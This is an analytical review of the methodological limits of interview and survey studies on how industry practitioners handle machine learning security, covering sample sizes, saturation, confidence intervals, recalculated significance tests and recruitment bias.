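# Methodological limits of practitioner studies on machine learning security

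## The studies, and how each was done

Machine learning (ML) security means protecting ML models, their data and the systems around them from deliberate attack. An ML model is a program that learns its behavior from examples instead of following hand-written rules. This gives attackers openings that ordinary software lacks, such as the chance to tamper with the examples or search for inputs that the model gets wrong. Such attacks and the defenses against them are called adversarial machine learning (AML). Academics have written several thousand papers on AML, but it is harder to find out what companies do about it. Since about 2019, a few groups of researchers have tried to find out by interviewing or surveying people who build, run or secure ML systems at work. This report calls that research practitioner studies.

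The best-known version of the claim that industry is unprepared to secure its ML systems comes from Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The team, all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organizations and concluded that industry practitioners are "not equipped with tactical and strategic tools" to protect their ML systems or to detect and respond to attacks on them. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, call this work seminal and conclude from it that most organizations protect themselves insufficiently. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), a proposal for better documentation of ML models, describes practitioners' awareness as something that "studies show is generally quite low", with two citations but no mention of how many people responded.

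In seven studies published between 2020 and 2026, researchers questioned practitioners directly. The smallest study had 12 respondents and the largest 271. In total, the researchers questioned fewer than 600 people, even counting two people at each of the 28 organizations in Microsoft's study and assuming that nobody answered twice.

### The attacks that respondents hear about

Researchers usually ask about four attacks, which are easier to understand once the parts of a model are clear. The training data X comes with right answers Y. For example, X might be photographs and Y the names of the things in them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) until the model f turns X into something close to Y. The owner then uses the model on new inputs and hopes that f still gives the right answer.

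In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes some of X or some of Y during training, so that the model learns the wrong thing and performs worse. A backdoor is a narrower version in which the model behaves normally except on inputs that contain a trigger the attacker chose. One respondent in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) described a case in which a partner's employees, who labeled training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

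In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to the trained model f, often only slightly, until f gives a wrong output or a specific output the attacker wants. The attacker does not interfere with training. Early research on evasion focused on spam filters.

In membership inference, the attacker queries the model and uses its outputs to work out whether a given record was in the training data. If the model comes from a hospital, that may be enough to reveal that a certain person was a patient there. In model stealing, the attacker queries the model to collect enough answers to build a copy that does the same job. The owner then loses exclusive use of a model that may have cost a lot to train.

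In the Microsoft study, Siva Kumar and colleagues showed their interviewees a list of eleven attacks and asked which one would hurt their organization most. Poisoning came first with ten votes and model stealing second with six. Grosse and colleagues took the attacks for their questionnaire from the top of this ranking, and Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, also used the Microsoft study to choose attacks for their interviews. When later studies agree with the first about which attacks matter, the agreement is a little less independent than it looks, because respondents could only rate the attacks on the list.

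How a survey describes attacks also matters. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, respondents read a two-sentence description of each attack without its name. One of the attacks, in which training data deletes the model after training, was fake. Some respondents reported high concern about it, but overall they rated it clearly less relevant than the real attacks, which gives some reassurance about the other ratings.

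### Interviews, questionnaires and samples

In an interview study, a researcher talks with one respondent at a time, usually following a guide that lists the topics and leaves room for follow-up questions. The team then "codes" the transcripts, which means that several people tag passages with themes and compare their tags. In a questionnaire study, every respondent gets the same questions, mostly with preset answers to choose from, and the researchers count the responses.

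Interviews and questionnaires each catch things that the other misses. When Mink and colleagues asked interviewees whether they knew about AML, and then asked them to explain it, some turned out to be thinking of generative adversarial networks, a method for producing synthetic data that shares the word "adversarial" with AML. A tick-box questionnaire would have recorded these people as knowing the subject. But an interview takes about an hour of two people's time, and the analysis takes far longer, so interview studies stay small.

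Whatever the form, getting from the people who answered to a statement about industry involves a few terms from survey statistics.

The target population is every person or organization that a claim covers. For "industry is unprepared", that would presumably be every organization that uses ML, and nobody has a list of those. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, looked for a reliable estimate of how many people in industry work with AI worldwide and could not find one. Researchers instead draw their respondents from a sampling frame, which is a list or channel such as a database of start-ups or the members of an online forum. The frame may be a small and unrepresentative part of the target population.

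In a probability sample, every member of the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection, as when a statistics office picks companies at random from a business register. These known chances let a statistician calculate how far the result is likely to lie from the true figure for the frame. A convenience sample consists of whoever the researchers could reach and who agreed to take part. Bieringer, Mink and Kakkad (whose study is described below) all used convenience samples, as did Grosse in both of her surveys. Recruitment is difficult because, as Bieringer and colleagues point out, only a small part of the workforce deals with ML, and many companies are wary of talking to outsiders about a subject that touches on compliance and trade secrets.

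The studies differ in their unit of analysis, which is the thing a researcher counts (here people, organizations or deployed systems), so their percentages cannot be compared directly. Bieringer and colleagues talked to 15 people from 11 companies, judging by the company codes in their list of participants. Three of the 15 worked at one healthcare company, two at one cybersecurity company and two at one business-intelligence company. Siva Kumar and colleagues counted organizations, while Mink and colleagues described people. In the 2024 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked anyone with several AI projects to answer about only one, and much of what they report is about systems.

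### Three sets of interviews

In a study published in 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of building ML models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organizations, though at smaller organizations these could be the same person. They describe the organizations by size, field and how they build their models, and all had made fairly serious investments in ML. Their account of the survey doesn't include the dates of the interviews or explain how they chose the organizations. The main finding is that 25 of the 28 organizations lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems and wanted guidance, though the paper later gives the count as 22 of 25. Only five organizations claimed a working knowledge of AML. Interviewees considered AI security important but were focused on older problems, and one security analyst said AML looked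 futuristic next to phishing and malware.

Bieringer and colleagues wanted to know how practitioners think about machine learning security. They held 15 interviews of about 40 minutes each at European start-ups, none of which had more than 200 employees. Interviewees first drew the steps through which data passes in one of their own ML projects, then marked where an attacker might get in. Towards the end, the researchers described specific attacks and asked how these would unfold in that project. The team had first approached two large multinationals, but both declined after an internal risk assessment. The researchers then looked for start-ups through public databases and their own contacts, wrote to people by email and on LinkedIn, and offered a 20-euro voucher. They stopped at 15 interviews because nothing new had come up after the eighth.

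Bieringer and colleagues reported in 2022 that their interviewees often mixed up adversarial machine learning with ordinary security. For example, a respondent would start on evasion and end up talking about access keys. Interviewees also thought in terms of whole workflows, while academic papers tend to study a single model. The researchers also reported that most interviewees lacked an adequate understanding of how to secure ML systems in production.

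The paper says these interviews took place between April and July 2019, but it also says they were remote because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the researchers chose attacks with the help of the 2020 Microsoft study. The stated year can hardly be right, and 2020 or 2021 seems more likely.

Mink and colleagues asked why companies have so few defenses. They advertised on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and paid $89 for a 90-minute interview. The advertisement did not mention security or privacy, to avoid attracting mainly people interested in the topic. Applicants needed at least a year's experience of developing predictive ML models, or of gathering data for them, in a company. Of the 23 people invited, two turned out in the interview to lack this experience. The remaining 21 were data scientists, data engineers and a few others, on five continents. Here too, the researchers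 stopped when no new themes emerged.

The study, published in August 2023, covered 21 practitioners. Nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning (AML), and only one had implemented a defense against it. The study's main result is a list of barriers. For instance, neither employers nor university courses asked these practitioners to learn about AML, and nobody had clear responsibility for defending the model. The researchers write that they sought a diverse sample rather than a representative one, and that their results do not generalize.

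### Four questionnaires

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, ran an online survey on awareness of security and privacy. Grosse and colleagues give its sample as 83 participants, while Kakkad and colleagues, in the study described below, give 72 and refer to interviews. The main finding, published in September 2021, was relatively low general awareness of privacy and security "among the ML practitioners surveyed". That phrase limits the finding to the respondents, but it is easy to drop in a citation. Awareness rose with years of work in ML but had no such link with academic education or field of occupation.

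For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse and colleagues collected 139 responses to an anonymous questionnaire of 32 questions. They first recruited people they knew, then joined Slack communities for ML practitioners and messaged members directly, because this brought in more people than public posts did. They monitored the sample's make-up and, when the share of women looked too low, approached women's communities in particular. They did not pay respondents. They had calculated beforehand that their planned statistical tests needed up to 97 respondents. After two and a half months they had 104, and they continued recruiting.

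The main finding, that attacks on ML do happen in practice, rests on small numbers. Twenty-four respondents (17.3 percent) reported that somebody had got around one of their AI systems. Five of their descriptions were of AML attacks, three of evasion and two of poisoning. In two of the evasion cases, the respondents doubted that anyone had acted on purpose. Many of the other descriptions were too vague to classify or concerned data breaches and ordinary intrusions.

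The paper dates from 2022 and gives the gap between its survey and Microsoft's as two to three years. One respondent named the vulnerabilities in Log4J, a widely used logging program, as a pressing worry. This probably refers to the vulnerabilities that became public in December 2021, in which case at least some of the answers were given after that.

The 2024 survey by Grosse and colleagues is the largest of the seven and has the clearest dates. Recruitment ran from 21 April to 6 July 2023, with another week for latecomers. Participants were recruited in much the same way as before, through personal contacts, Twitter, LinkedIn and Slack communities, and were again unpaid. Of the 271 people who took part, 201 answered all the questions. The 43 questions covered respondents' background, their AI projects and AI security. The main questions were whether outsiders could see the training data,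 whether they could query the model and how many times, and whether they could see its outputs.

The researchers used these answers to check the threat models in academic papers, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. They found that the conditions for all six attacks under study (the four above, plus backdoors and an attack that infers properties of the training data) exist somewhere in practice, but that academics tend to assume the attacker has more knowledge or ability than is realistic. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers used for comparison, the attacker alters 10 to 30 percent of the training data, a range that fits at most 11 percent of the respondents. These findings concern how exposed systems are and give little information about how well anyone defends them, so they are not evidence that industry is unprepared.

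For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 people who worked in ML or security. They recruited through posters at the 2023 conference of WiCyS, an organization for women in cybersecurity, and a notice on a message board for alumni of their university. Twenty-four people responded, and the researchers chose the 12 from among them. Each received $5 for completing a ten-minute online questionnaire, which the researchers also call an interview. (A second part of the paper covers students who try out security exercises.) The main finding is that a background in cybersecurity correlated with greater concern about adversarial machine learning, whereas a background in ML made no detectable difference. The paper came out in February 2026, but recruitment dates back to the 2023 conference, so the answers may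 be older than the publication date suggests.

### Language models and agents

Most of this fieldwork concerns models that classify or predict. Mink and colleagues required participants to have experience with predictive models, and in 2023 Grosse and colleagues did not send their questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT. Large language models (LLMs) produce text, and agents are LLMs that can run commands and change files on their own. Both have since changed what a company has to secure, and findings from the older samples cannot be generalized to them.

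*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) comes closer. It is a survey of 201 developers who use AI coding agents, and it covers how carefully they check an agent's proposed actions before approving them. Of these developers, 147 (73 percent) knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as generated code with passwords or keys written into it. Those who knew were no more careful about approvals, even after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents and how they had joined the survey. The respondents use agents but are not necessarily responsible for protecting them, so the survey is relevant to the other seven studies but does not belong in the same group.

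In the table, a date of fieldwork stands where the authors give a credible one, and otherwise the date of publication.

| Study | Form and recruitment | Respondents | Date | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Interviews with a developer and a security person at each organization | 28 organizations | Published 2020 | 25 of 28 lack the right tools |
| Boenisch and colleagues | Online questionnaire | 83 people | Published September 2021 | Relatively low awareness of security and privacy |
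| Bieringer and colleagues | Interviews with drawings; start-up databases, own contacts, LinkedIn, email | 15 people | Published 2022 | AML and ordinary security mixed up |
| Grosse and colleagues (2022) | Online questionnaire; own contacts, direct messages on Slack | 139 people | Published 2022 | Some evasion and poisoning in practice |
| Mink and colleagues | Interviews; paid job on Upwork | 21 people | Published August 2023 | Nearly half did not know AML; all but one had no defense |
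| Grosse and colleagues (2024) | Online questionnaire; own contacts, Slack, LinkedIn, Twitter | 271 people | April to July 2023 | All six attacks possible, but academics assume too much access |
| Kakkad and colleagues | Online questionnaire; conference posters, alumni board | 12 people | Recruited from 2023, published February 2026 | Security background goes with concern about AML |
| *From Delegation to Action Approval* | Questionnaire; more than one channel | 201 users of coding agents | Published 2026 | 73 percent knew of an incident, without more careful approval |

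The studies' headline findings are about quite different problems: missing tools, low awareness, confused concepts and absent defenses. An organization could have any one of these without the rest, although they all sound like unpreparedness.

### From one answer to a claim about industry

Siva Kumar and colleagues quote a bank as saying that it wants to protect the client and employee information in its ML models but has no plan in place. The remark came from someone at the bank, speaking to someone from Microsoft. Using it to support a claim about industry relies on several assumptions.

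1. The remark goes into a count with those from 27 other organizations, and the count has to be large enough for its purpose. Showing that a problem exists takes very few cases. Showing how common it is takes many more.
2. The bank is in the count because Microsoft approached it, or the other way round, and because it agreed to talk. Organizations that nobody reached, or that declined, would have to resemble it in the respects that matter.
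3. There were two banks in the study, along with ten cybersecurity organizations and one food processor. An overall share from such a mixture carries over to industry only if industry is mixed in a similar way, or if the kind of organization makes no difference.
4. The person has to know what the bank does about ML security and be willing to describe it accurately to an outsider. Someone who inspected the bank's systems, or who put the same question to a random sample of banks, might come back with another picture.
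5. Finally, "we have no plan" has to mean what the claim means by unprepared, or by low maturity (security practices that are not yet established, repeatable and effective). Words shift easily at this point. Siva Kumar and colleagues counted organizations that lacked the right tools. In the retelling by Kakkad and colleagues, the majority of ML engineers and incident responders lacked the skills.

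## What small interview samples can show

Most interviewers in practitioner studies wanted to learn whether a barrier exists and how it works, and a few hour-long interviews can be enough for that. People often dismiss these studies because they are small, and 21 interviews do look like a poor basis for a statement about an industry, but most of the studies were not designed to measure how common a barrier is.

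Mink and colleagues, for example, asked their interviewees how they decide what to learn. Far more new ML material appears than anyone can read, so the interviewees mostly learned what a project, a compliance course or a degree required. Clients and managers set many of the project requirements, and interviewees doubted that these people knew about AML. One interviewee had taken security certifications to convince big clients, but none of the interviewees had come across AML in such a course. Practitioners therefore have no reason to learn about AML, because the people who could require it don't know about it. A questionnaire could have shown that most respondents had no training in AML, but it would probably not have revealed this explanation, because researchers can only list answers they have already thought of.

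Only one interviewee, who worked for a defense contractor and saw attacks all the time, could recall a task that explicitly involved AML. Even there, clients often didn't ask for protection, and the team had to insist on it. This case fits the explanation, since regular attacks gave the team a reason to learn that didn't depend on its clients. One case can't confirm it, but it suggests where researchers could look next.

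A small interview study can support a conditional claim about other companies: practitioners probably won't learn about AML if the people who set requirements don't know about it and nothing else promotes the subject. Readers can check whether a particular bank meets these conditions before applying the claim to it, but the interviews provide little evidence of how many banks do. A single case can also disprove a universal claim. One of the 21 interviewees had implemented a defense, so if that person's account is right, the claim that "nobody in industry defends their models" is false, regardless of how the researchers found that person.

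Mink and colleagues chose not to measure prevalence, the share of practitioners who face each roadblock. They also didn't calculate inter-rater reliability, a score for how often two people who tag the same transcript choose the same tags. Two authors did tag each transcript independently and then met to settle their differences, which they attributed to remarks that one of them had missed. They say they left out the score because they were looking for whether roadblocks existed, and because people who aim for high agreement may simplify what participants said to fit the available tags.

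The first reason seems right for prevalence but less convincing for agreement. Even the claim that a barrier exists depends on someone reading a passage correctly, and a second reader might disagree. The paper's long quotations help because they let outsiders check at least some of the readings.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. They interviewed 25 people in security operations centers (SOCs) about using LLMs in their work, which is to watch an organization's systems for attacks and respond to them. They don't treat the frequency of a theme as evidence of its importance, and they write "many" or "a majority" instead of giving counts. This avoids false precision, but readers can still easily misread "a majority of our participants" as "most SOCs".

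### When researchers stop interviewing

Interviewers usually justify their sample size by saturation, the point at which further interviews yield no new themes. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* traces the idea to the sociologists Glaser and Strauss, who in 1967 used the term more narrowly, for the point at which new data no longer changed the theory they were building from interviews and field notes. Mink and colleagues use the old term, "theoretical saturation", for the newer and looser idea that no new themes emerge.

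The number 12 appears often in this literature. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, re-examined sixty interviews with women in two West African countries to see when new themes stopped appearing. According to the review *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*, this happened by the twelfth interview, but Guest and colleagues warned that their interviewees were fairly alike and their questions focused. The review also cites a cross-cultural study that needed 20 to 40 interviews to find the themes its sites shared.

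Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, collected 23 articles that tested saturation, 17 with real data and six with statistical models. The studies with real data mostly reached saturation within 9 to 17 interviews, mainly with similar interviewees and narrow aims. Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024), in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, suggest nine interviews for theme saturation and 24 for meaning saturation. For example, about nine interviews are enough to hear practitioners say that nobody is responsible for defending the model, and about 24 are enough to understand the different things they mean by it.

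By these standards, the 15 interviews by Bieringer and colleagues and the 21 by Mink and colleagues are a normal number for finding themes but slightly too few for understanding them. Mink and colleagues also chose their interviewees for diversity, including people who worked on real estate prices, speech recognition, oil reserves and military intelligence. Benchmarks based on groups of similar people may be too low for such a varied group.

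The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke have a more basic objection. In their view, researchers create themes by interpreting transcripts rather than finding them there, so a new reading of the same transcripts can always produce another theme. Whether new themes appear therefore depends on the researchers as well as the interviewees. Thurner and colleagues follow Braun and Clarke in rejecting inter-rater reliability, but they stopped recruiting because interviews 19 to 25 had produced no substantial new themes, which is the kind of rule that Braun and Clarke question.

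A team that asks similar people the same questions will run out of new answers fairly soon, even if the questions miss important topics. If the interview guide contains nothing about suppliers, for example, the transcripts may contain little about them whether the team conducts 15 interviews or 50.

Kirsti Malterud and colleagues proposed "information power" as an alternative. The more relevant information each interview holds, the fewer interviews a study needs. Information power depends on five things: how narrow the aim is, how well the interviewees' experience fits it, how much established theory the researchers can use, how good the conversation is, and whether the analysis goes deep into a few cases or compares many. The concept doesn't set a required number of interviews, but it helps in comparing the studies. The samples in Mink and colleagues' and Kakkad and colleagues' studies look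 similar by number of participants, but Mink and colleagues had nearly 28 hours of recordings, at an average of 80 minutes per interview, while Kakkad and colleagues had 12 ten-minute questionnaires.

### The chance of hearing about a barrier

The size of a sample does limit which barriers the researchers are likely to hear about. Suppose that a share p of the target population faces a certain barrier, that the interviewees are a random draw from this population, and that everybody who faces the barrier mentions it. One interview then misses it with probability 1 − p, and n interviews all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of hearing about it at least once is

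1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a barrier affects 10 percent of practitioners, the chance that at least one interviewee is affected by it is 72 percent with 12 interviews and 89 percent with 21. The table lists this chance for four sample sizes from the practitioner studies.

| Share of population affected | 12 interviews | 15 interviews | 21 interviews | 28 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 97% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
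| 10% | 72% | 79% | 89% | 95% |
| 5% | 46% | 54% | 66% | 76% |
| 1% | 11% | 14% | 19% | 25% |

Small interview samples are good at finding common barriers but often miss rare ones. If ten barriers each affected a tenth of practitioners, 21 interviews would miss about one of them on average. This matters for security because an attacker may look for a rare arrangement, such as a hospital that lets anybody query its model.

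The same arithmetic applies to deciding when to stop interviewing. Bieringer and colleagues stopped after seven interviews in a row produced nothing new, as did Thurner and colleagues. If a barrier affects 10 percent of people and hasn't come up yet, the chance that seven more interviews all miss it is 0.9^7, or 48 percent. Seven such interviews therefore can't rule out further themes, but they are decent evidence against one that half the population would raise, because the chance of all seven missing it is under 1 percent.

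The formula overestimates the chance that real interviews will reveal a barrier. If a barrier affects 10 percent of practitioners but only half of them think to mention it, the chance of hearing about it in 21 interviews falls from 89 to 66 percent. Colleagues also tend to share barriers. The 15 people in the study by Bieringer and colleagues came from 11 companies, so for a company-wide problem, such as a missing budget, the sample is closer to 11 than to 15. If a tenth of companies have the problem, the chance of hearing about it falls from 79 to 69 percent.

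### Reading the counts as if they came from a random draw

Readers will want to turn counts into percentages whatever the interviewers intended, so it is worth working out what the counts would mean in the best case, if the sample were random.

The most repeated count comes from Siva Kumar and colleagues. In their introduction, they write that 25 of 28 organizations lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems, but in their findings they give 22 of 25. The difference comes from three government organizations that did not answer the question satisfactorily. Of the other 25, three said they secure their ML systems today and 22 said they don't. The 25 in the introduction is probably these 22 plus the three without a satisfactory answer.

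Twenty-two of 25 is 88 percent. To see how far chance alone could have moved this figure, one can calculate a 95 percent confidence interval, a range built so that, over many repeated random draws, about 95 of 100 such ranges would contain the true share. The textbook formula gives a range of 75 to 101 percent here, which is impossible at the top end. The Wilson interval avoids this. With p as the share in the sample, n as the sample size and z = 1.96, it runs from the lower to the upper value of

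[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 22 of 25, the interval is about 70 to 96 percent, and for 25 of 28 it is 73 to 96 percent. If the three government organizations all had the right tools, the count becomes 22 of 28 and the interval 60 to 90 percent. All three intervals are entirely above 50 percent. If Microsoft had drawn these organizations at random, 28 would have been more than enough to conclude that most organizations lacked the right tools, but not enough to distinguish 70 percent from 95 percent.

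Rankings are less robust. In the same study, poisoning got ten votes as the most harmful attack and model stealing got six. If organizations were equally likely to pick either, 16 votes would split at least this unevenly about 45 percent of the time. The votes for all attacks also add up to 29, even though each of the 28 organizations could supposedly pick only one. The order of the top two is therefore weak evidence of which attack organizations consider more harmful.

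None of the 21 practitioners in the study by Mink and colleagues reported monitoring their models for adversarial threats. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the true share is about 13 percent, because if 13 percent of practitioners did such monitoring, a random sample of 21 would miss all of them about 5 percent of the time (0.87^21 is roughly 0.05). One interviewee had a defense, which gives a 95 percent Wilson interval of 1 to 23 percent. "Nearly half" did not know about AML, and if that means ten people, the interval is 28 to 68 percent. The near absence of defenses and monitoring therefore holds up fairly well against chance, but the share who don't know about AML could be anywhere in a wide middle range.

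These intervals cover only chance error, not the possibility that participants differ from non-participants or that an answer was wrong, and no calculation on the counts alone can correct for either. Siva Kumar and colleagues write that their 28 organizations may not represent everyone who uses ML, and that security-sensitive organizations make up much of the sample. If the true share among all organizations were 50 percent, a random sample would very rarely produce 22 of 25, but an unrepresentative one easily could. Interviewing ten times as many organizations found in the same way would narrow the interval but would not make the sample more representative.

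### Twelve respondents and six tests

Unlike most of the interviewers, Kakkad and colleagues ran significance tests on a very small sample. They used six tests to check whether their 12 respondents' concern about AML depended on work experience or education in cybersecurity, ML or privacy, and reported a correlation wherever the p-value was below 0.05. Three were: work experience in cybersecurity (0.017), education in cybersecurity (0.035) and education in privacy (0.001).

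If the six tests were independent and no background had an effect, the chance of at least one result falling below 0.05 by luck would be 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26 percent. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.05/6, or 0.0083. Of the printed results, only the one for education in privacy is below this threshold.

It is also unclear what the paper measured as "concern". The paper gives question 13 as the measure in all six tests, but question 13 in the printed questionnaire asks for agreement with the statement "Machine learning is essential in today's computer ecosystem." This looks like a numbering mistake. The tables in the appendix have columns from "extremely relevant" to "not relevant", which are the answers to question 10, on how relevant security is to ML, and the appendix also describes the tests as being about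 relevance. Question 10 is much closer to concern, but someone can consider security highly relevant without being worried, and other items in the questionnaire asked directly how concerned respondents would be.

The appendix also contains enough detail to redo the tests. The authors used Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. It takes the totals as given (seven respondents with education in cybersecurity and five without, for instance) and works through all the ways in which the answers could have fallen among them. These are the answers for education in cybersecurity:

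| | Extremely relevant | Moderately relevant | Relevant, but no interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education in cybersecurity | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| No education in cybersecurity | 3 | 1 | 1 |

There are 792 ways to choose which seven of the 12 people have the education, and 28 of them produce exactly this table. The paper reports 28/792, or 0.035, as its result, but this is the probability of the observed table alone. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as unusual as the observed one, so it must also include every other table that is equally or less likely. Those tables account for another 29 ways, which makes the p-value 57/792, or 0.072.

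The same thing happens in the other tests, which also contain some arithmetic errors. The last two columns of the following table are recalculated from the printed data.

| Background | Printed result | Probability of the observed table alone | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience in cybersecurity | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.80 |
| Work experience in ML | 0.101 | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| Work experience in privacy | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.43 |
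| Education in cybersecurity | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Education in ML | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.07 |
| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.177 | 0.73 |

None of the six p-values is below 0.05, even without a correction. The one printed result that survives Bonferroni is a miscalculation. Work experience in ML shows most clearly why the probability of a single table is misleading: 0.101 looks fairly small, but no other arrangement of these answers is likelier. (The table for education in ML carries the label of question 8 in the appendix, but its result matches the one for question 5. The appendix also has a seventh test, with a printed result of 0.007, against what the authors call question 20. The answers fit question 17, on whether people keep up with threats, and the p-value is 0.21.)

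Even the direction of the effect is doubtful. These tables don't support the conclusion by Kakkad and colleagues that people with a background in cybersecurity are more likely to think about security in ML, while a background in ML doesn't matter. Only one of the seven respondents with education in cybersecurity called security extremely relevant, compared with three of the five without it. Three of the four respondents with education in ML called it extremely relevant, compared with one of the other eight.

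It would be just as wrong to conclude that background makes no difference, because a test on twelve people can detect only enormous differences. With groups of seven and five, even a split of six of seven (86 percent) against one of five (20 percent) would give a p-value of 0.07.

The paper acknowledges some of these limits, including that it has too little data to generalize to the whole industry and that many respondents came from the researchers' own university, Carnegie Mellon. In places it calls the evidence exploratory, but it also says that the analysis "confirmed" the influence of background. The small sample is less of a problem for the open questions. Five of the 12 respondents said they had come across security vulnerabilities in ML projects they worked on, and one warned that attackers could easily evade the step in which a defensive system extracts features from its input. An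 interviewer can follow up on statements like these.

### Language models as respondents

Security experts are busy and often can't talk about their work, so some researchers have considered using language models to answer in their place. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues proposed a way to test this in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) and tried it on surveys of security operations center (SOC) staff.

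Researchers gave a questionnaire about the use of AI in security operations centres (SOCs) to six professionals: two managers, two analysts and two specialists. They then prompted six language models to answer as these people, giving each model their backgrounds but none of their answers, and repeated this ten times for a total of 60 simulated responses per model. The professionals disagreed with one another a good deal. The models' answers did not closely match the professionals' answers or each other's, and tended to be moderate and in line with general best practice, even when the assigned backgrounds were quite different.

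Six people are a small comparison group, and the researchers recruited them through their own contacts. But Giarimpampa and colleagues also compared the models with a published study of 20 practitioners and with yearly industry surveys from 2017 to 2025 (except 2020). In the comparison with the 20 practitioners, each model produced nearly the same distribution of answers every time. These distributions were close to the human one on a measure of overall shape, but most were far off on a measure that penalizes errors in rarely chosen answers. In the yearly surveys, the models did not follow the changes in practitioners' answers, and they did no better for years before their training data ended than for years after.

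The models included GPT-4, GPT-4o and two small versions of Llama, all well behind what was available when the paper came out in August 2026. The researchers also used a simple prompt without examples. Newer models might well imitate SOC staff better, but these results don't show whether they do.

Even a more realistic simulation would not add a respondent. Suppose six real people split three to three on a yes-or-no question. The Wilson interval is 19 to 81 percent. If 60 simulated answers split 30 to 30, counting them as 60 people would shrink the interval to 38 to 62 percent without any new information about another organization. The model may have been trained on a lot of text about SOCs, but that text does not show whether a particular company monitors its models, and ten runs of one persona all come from the same source. The loss of variety is a particular problem for interview research,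 where researchers often do another interview to find an unusual answer.

Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend using language models to try out questionnaires and come up with hypotheses, but advise against replacing experts with them. In a study of ML security, researchers might use a model to find ambiguous questions or possible barriers that the interview guide leaves out. They would then have to ask practitioners whether those barriers exist.

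## How respondents are recruited and who chooses to answer

To become a respondent in a practitioner study, a person had to see the invitation, decide that the topic was worth their time and pass any checks the researchers applied. People who know or care about AML may have been more likely to do all three. The selection ratio measures this difference by dividing the chance that someone with a trait ends up in the sample by the chance for someone without it. If the ratio for AML knowledge is 1, the sample has about the right share of people who know about AML, even if the recruitment method seems odd, whereas a ratio of 3 means the sample has too many of them.

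Nobody has measured this ratio for any of the studies, but their recruitment channels differ enough that one can guess the direction of each result's bias.

### A security conference

Kakkad and colleagues recruited with posters at WiCyS, a cybersecurity conference, which would have missed most ML engineers with no interest in security. Their notice to Carnegie Mellon alumni could have reached some of these engineers, but the university runs a well-known platform for security exercises and may have more security-minded graduates than most.

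Nine of the 12 respondents had worked in cybersecurity and ten had worked with ML, so at least seven had done both. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, only 30 percent reported knowledge of both fields. The smaller study mainly misses people who build models and never deal with security, who are probably the majority of model builders. Its figures for awareness or concern are therefore probably too high. The respondents' gender might slightly offset this, because women in the 2022 survey rated model stealing as less relevant than men did, and a conference for women in cybersecurity presumably attracts mostly women. But that difference was one of many the researchers tested, so it is weak evidence.

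Conference recruitment also affects correlations. To find out whether a security background is correlated with concern about AML, researchers need enough respondents without that background, and those respondents should be typical of people without it. Kakkad and colleagues had only three respondents with no work experience in cybersecurity. All three had either attended a security conference or answered a notice about the study, so they may well have been more interested in security than most people without such experience.

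An invented example shows how much people's choice to take part can distort a study's results. In a group of 1,000 ML practitioners, 200 have a security background. Of these, 60 percent worry about adversarial machine learning, compared with 25 percent of the other 800. Everyone with a security background has a 20 percent chance of joining the study, whether or not they worry. Among the others, 10 percent of those who worry join, but only 1 percent of those who don't.

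| | Worried, in the population | Worried respondents | Unworried respondents | Worried, in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security background | 60% | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| No security background | 25% | 20 | 6 | 77% |

In the population, people without a security background are less worried than people with one. They look more worried in the sample because the unworried ML engineers did not take part.

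The general rule uses odds ratios. The odds of being worried are the number of worried people divided by the number of unworried people, and the odds ratio compares these odds between people with and without a security background. If a and b are the chances that worried and unworried people with the background join the study, and c and d are the same chances for people without it, then

odds ratio in the sample = odds ratio in the population × (a × d)/(b × c).

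In this example, the population's odds ratio is 4.5 and the factor is (0.2 × 0.01)/(0.2 × 0.1) = 0.1, so the sample's odds ratio is 4.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. Recruitment leaves the odds ratio unchanged only if the factor is 1, which means worry raises the chance of joining by the same multiple in both groups.

The same mechanism can create a correlation that doesn't exist in the population. If 30 percent of both groups were worried, these chances of joining would give a sample in which 30 percent of those with a security background were worried and 81 percent of those without. The factor can also be above 1, for instance if security people mostly joined because they were worried and ML people mostly for the $5. Then the "expertise effect" that Kakkad and colleagues report could appear in a population where expertise makes no difference. Their printed answers lean the other way. The first example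 would produce such a pattern, but so could chance in a sample of 12.

### Slack groups and personal contacts

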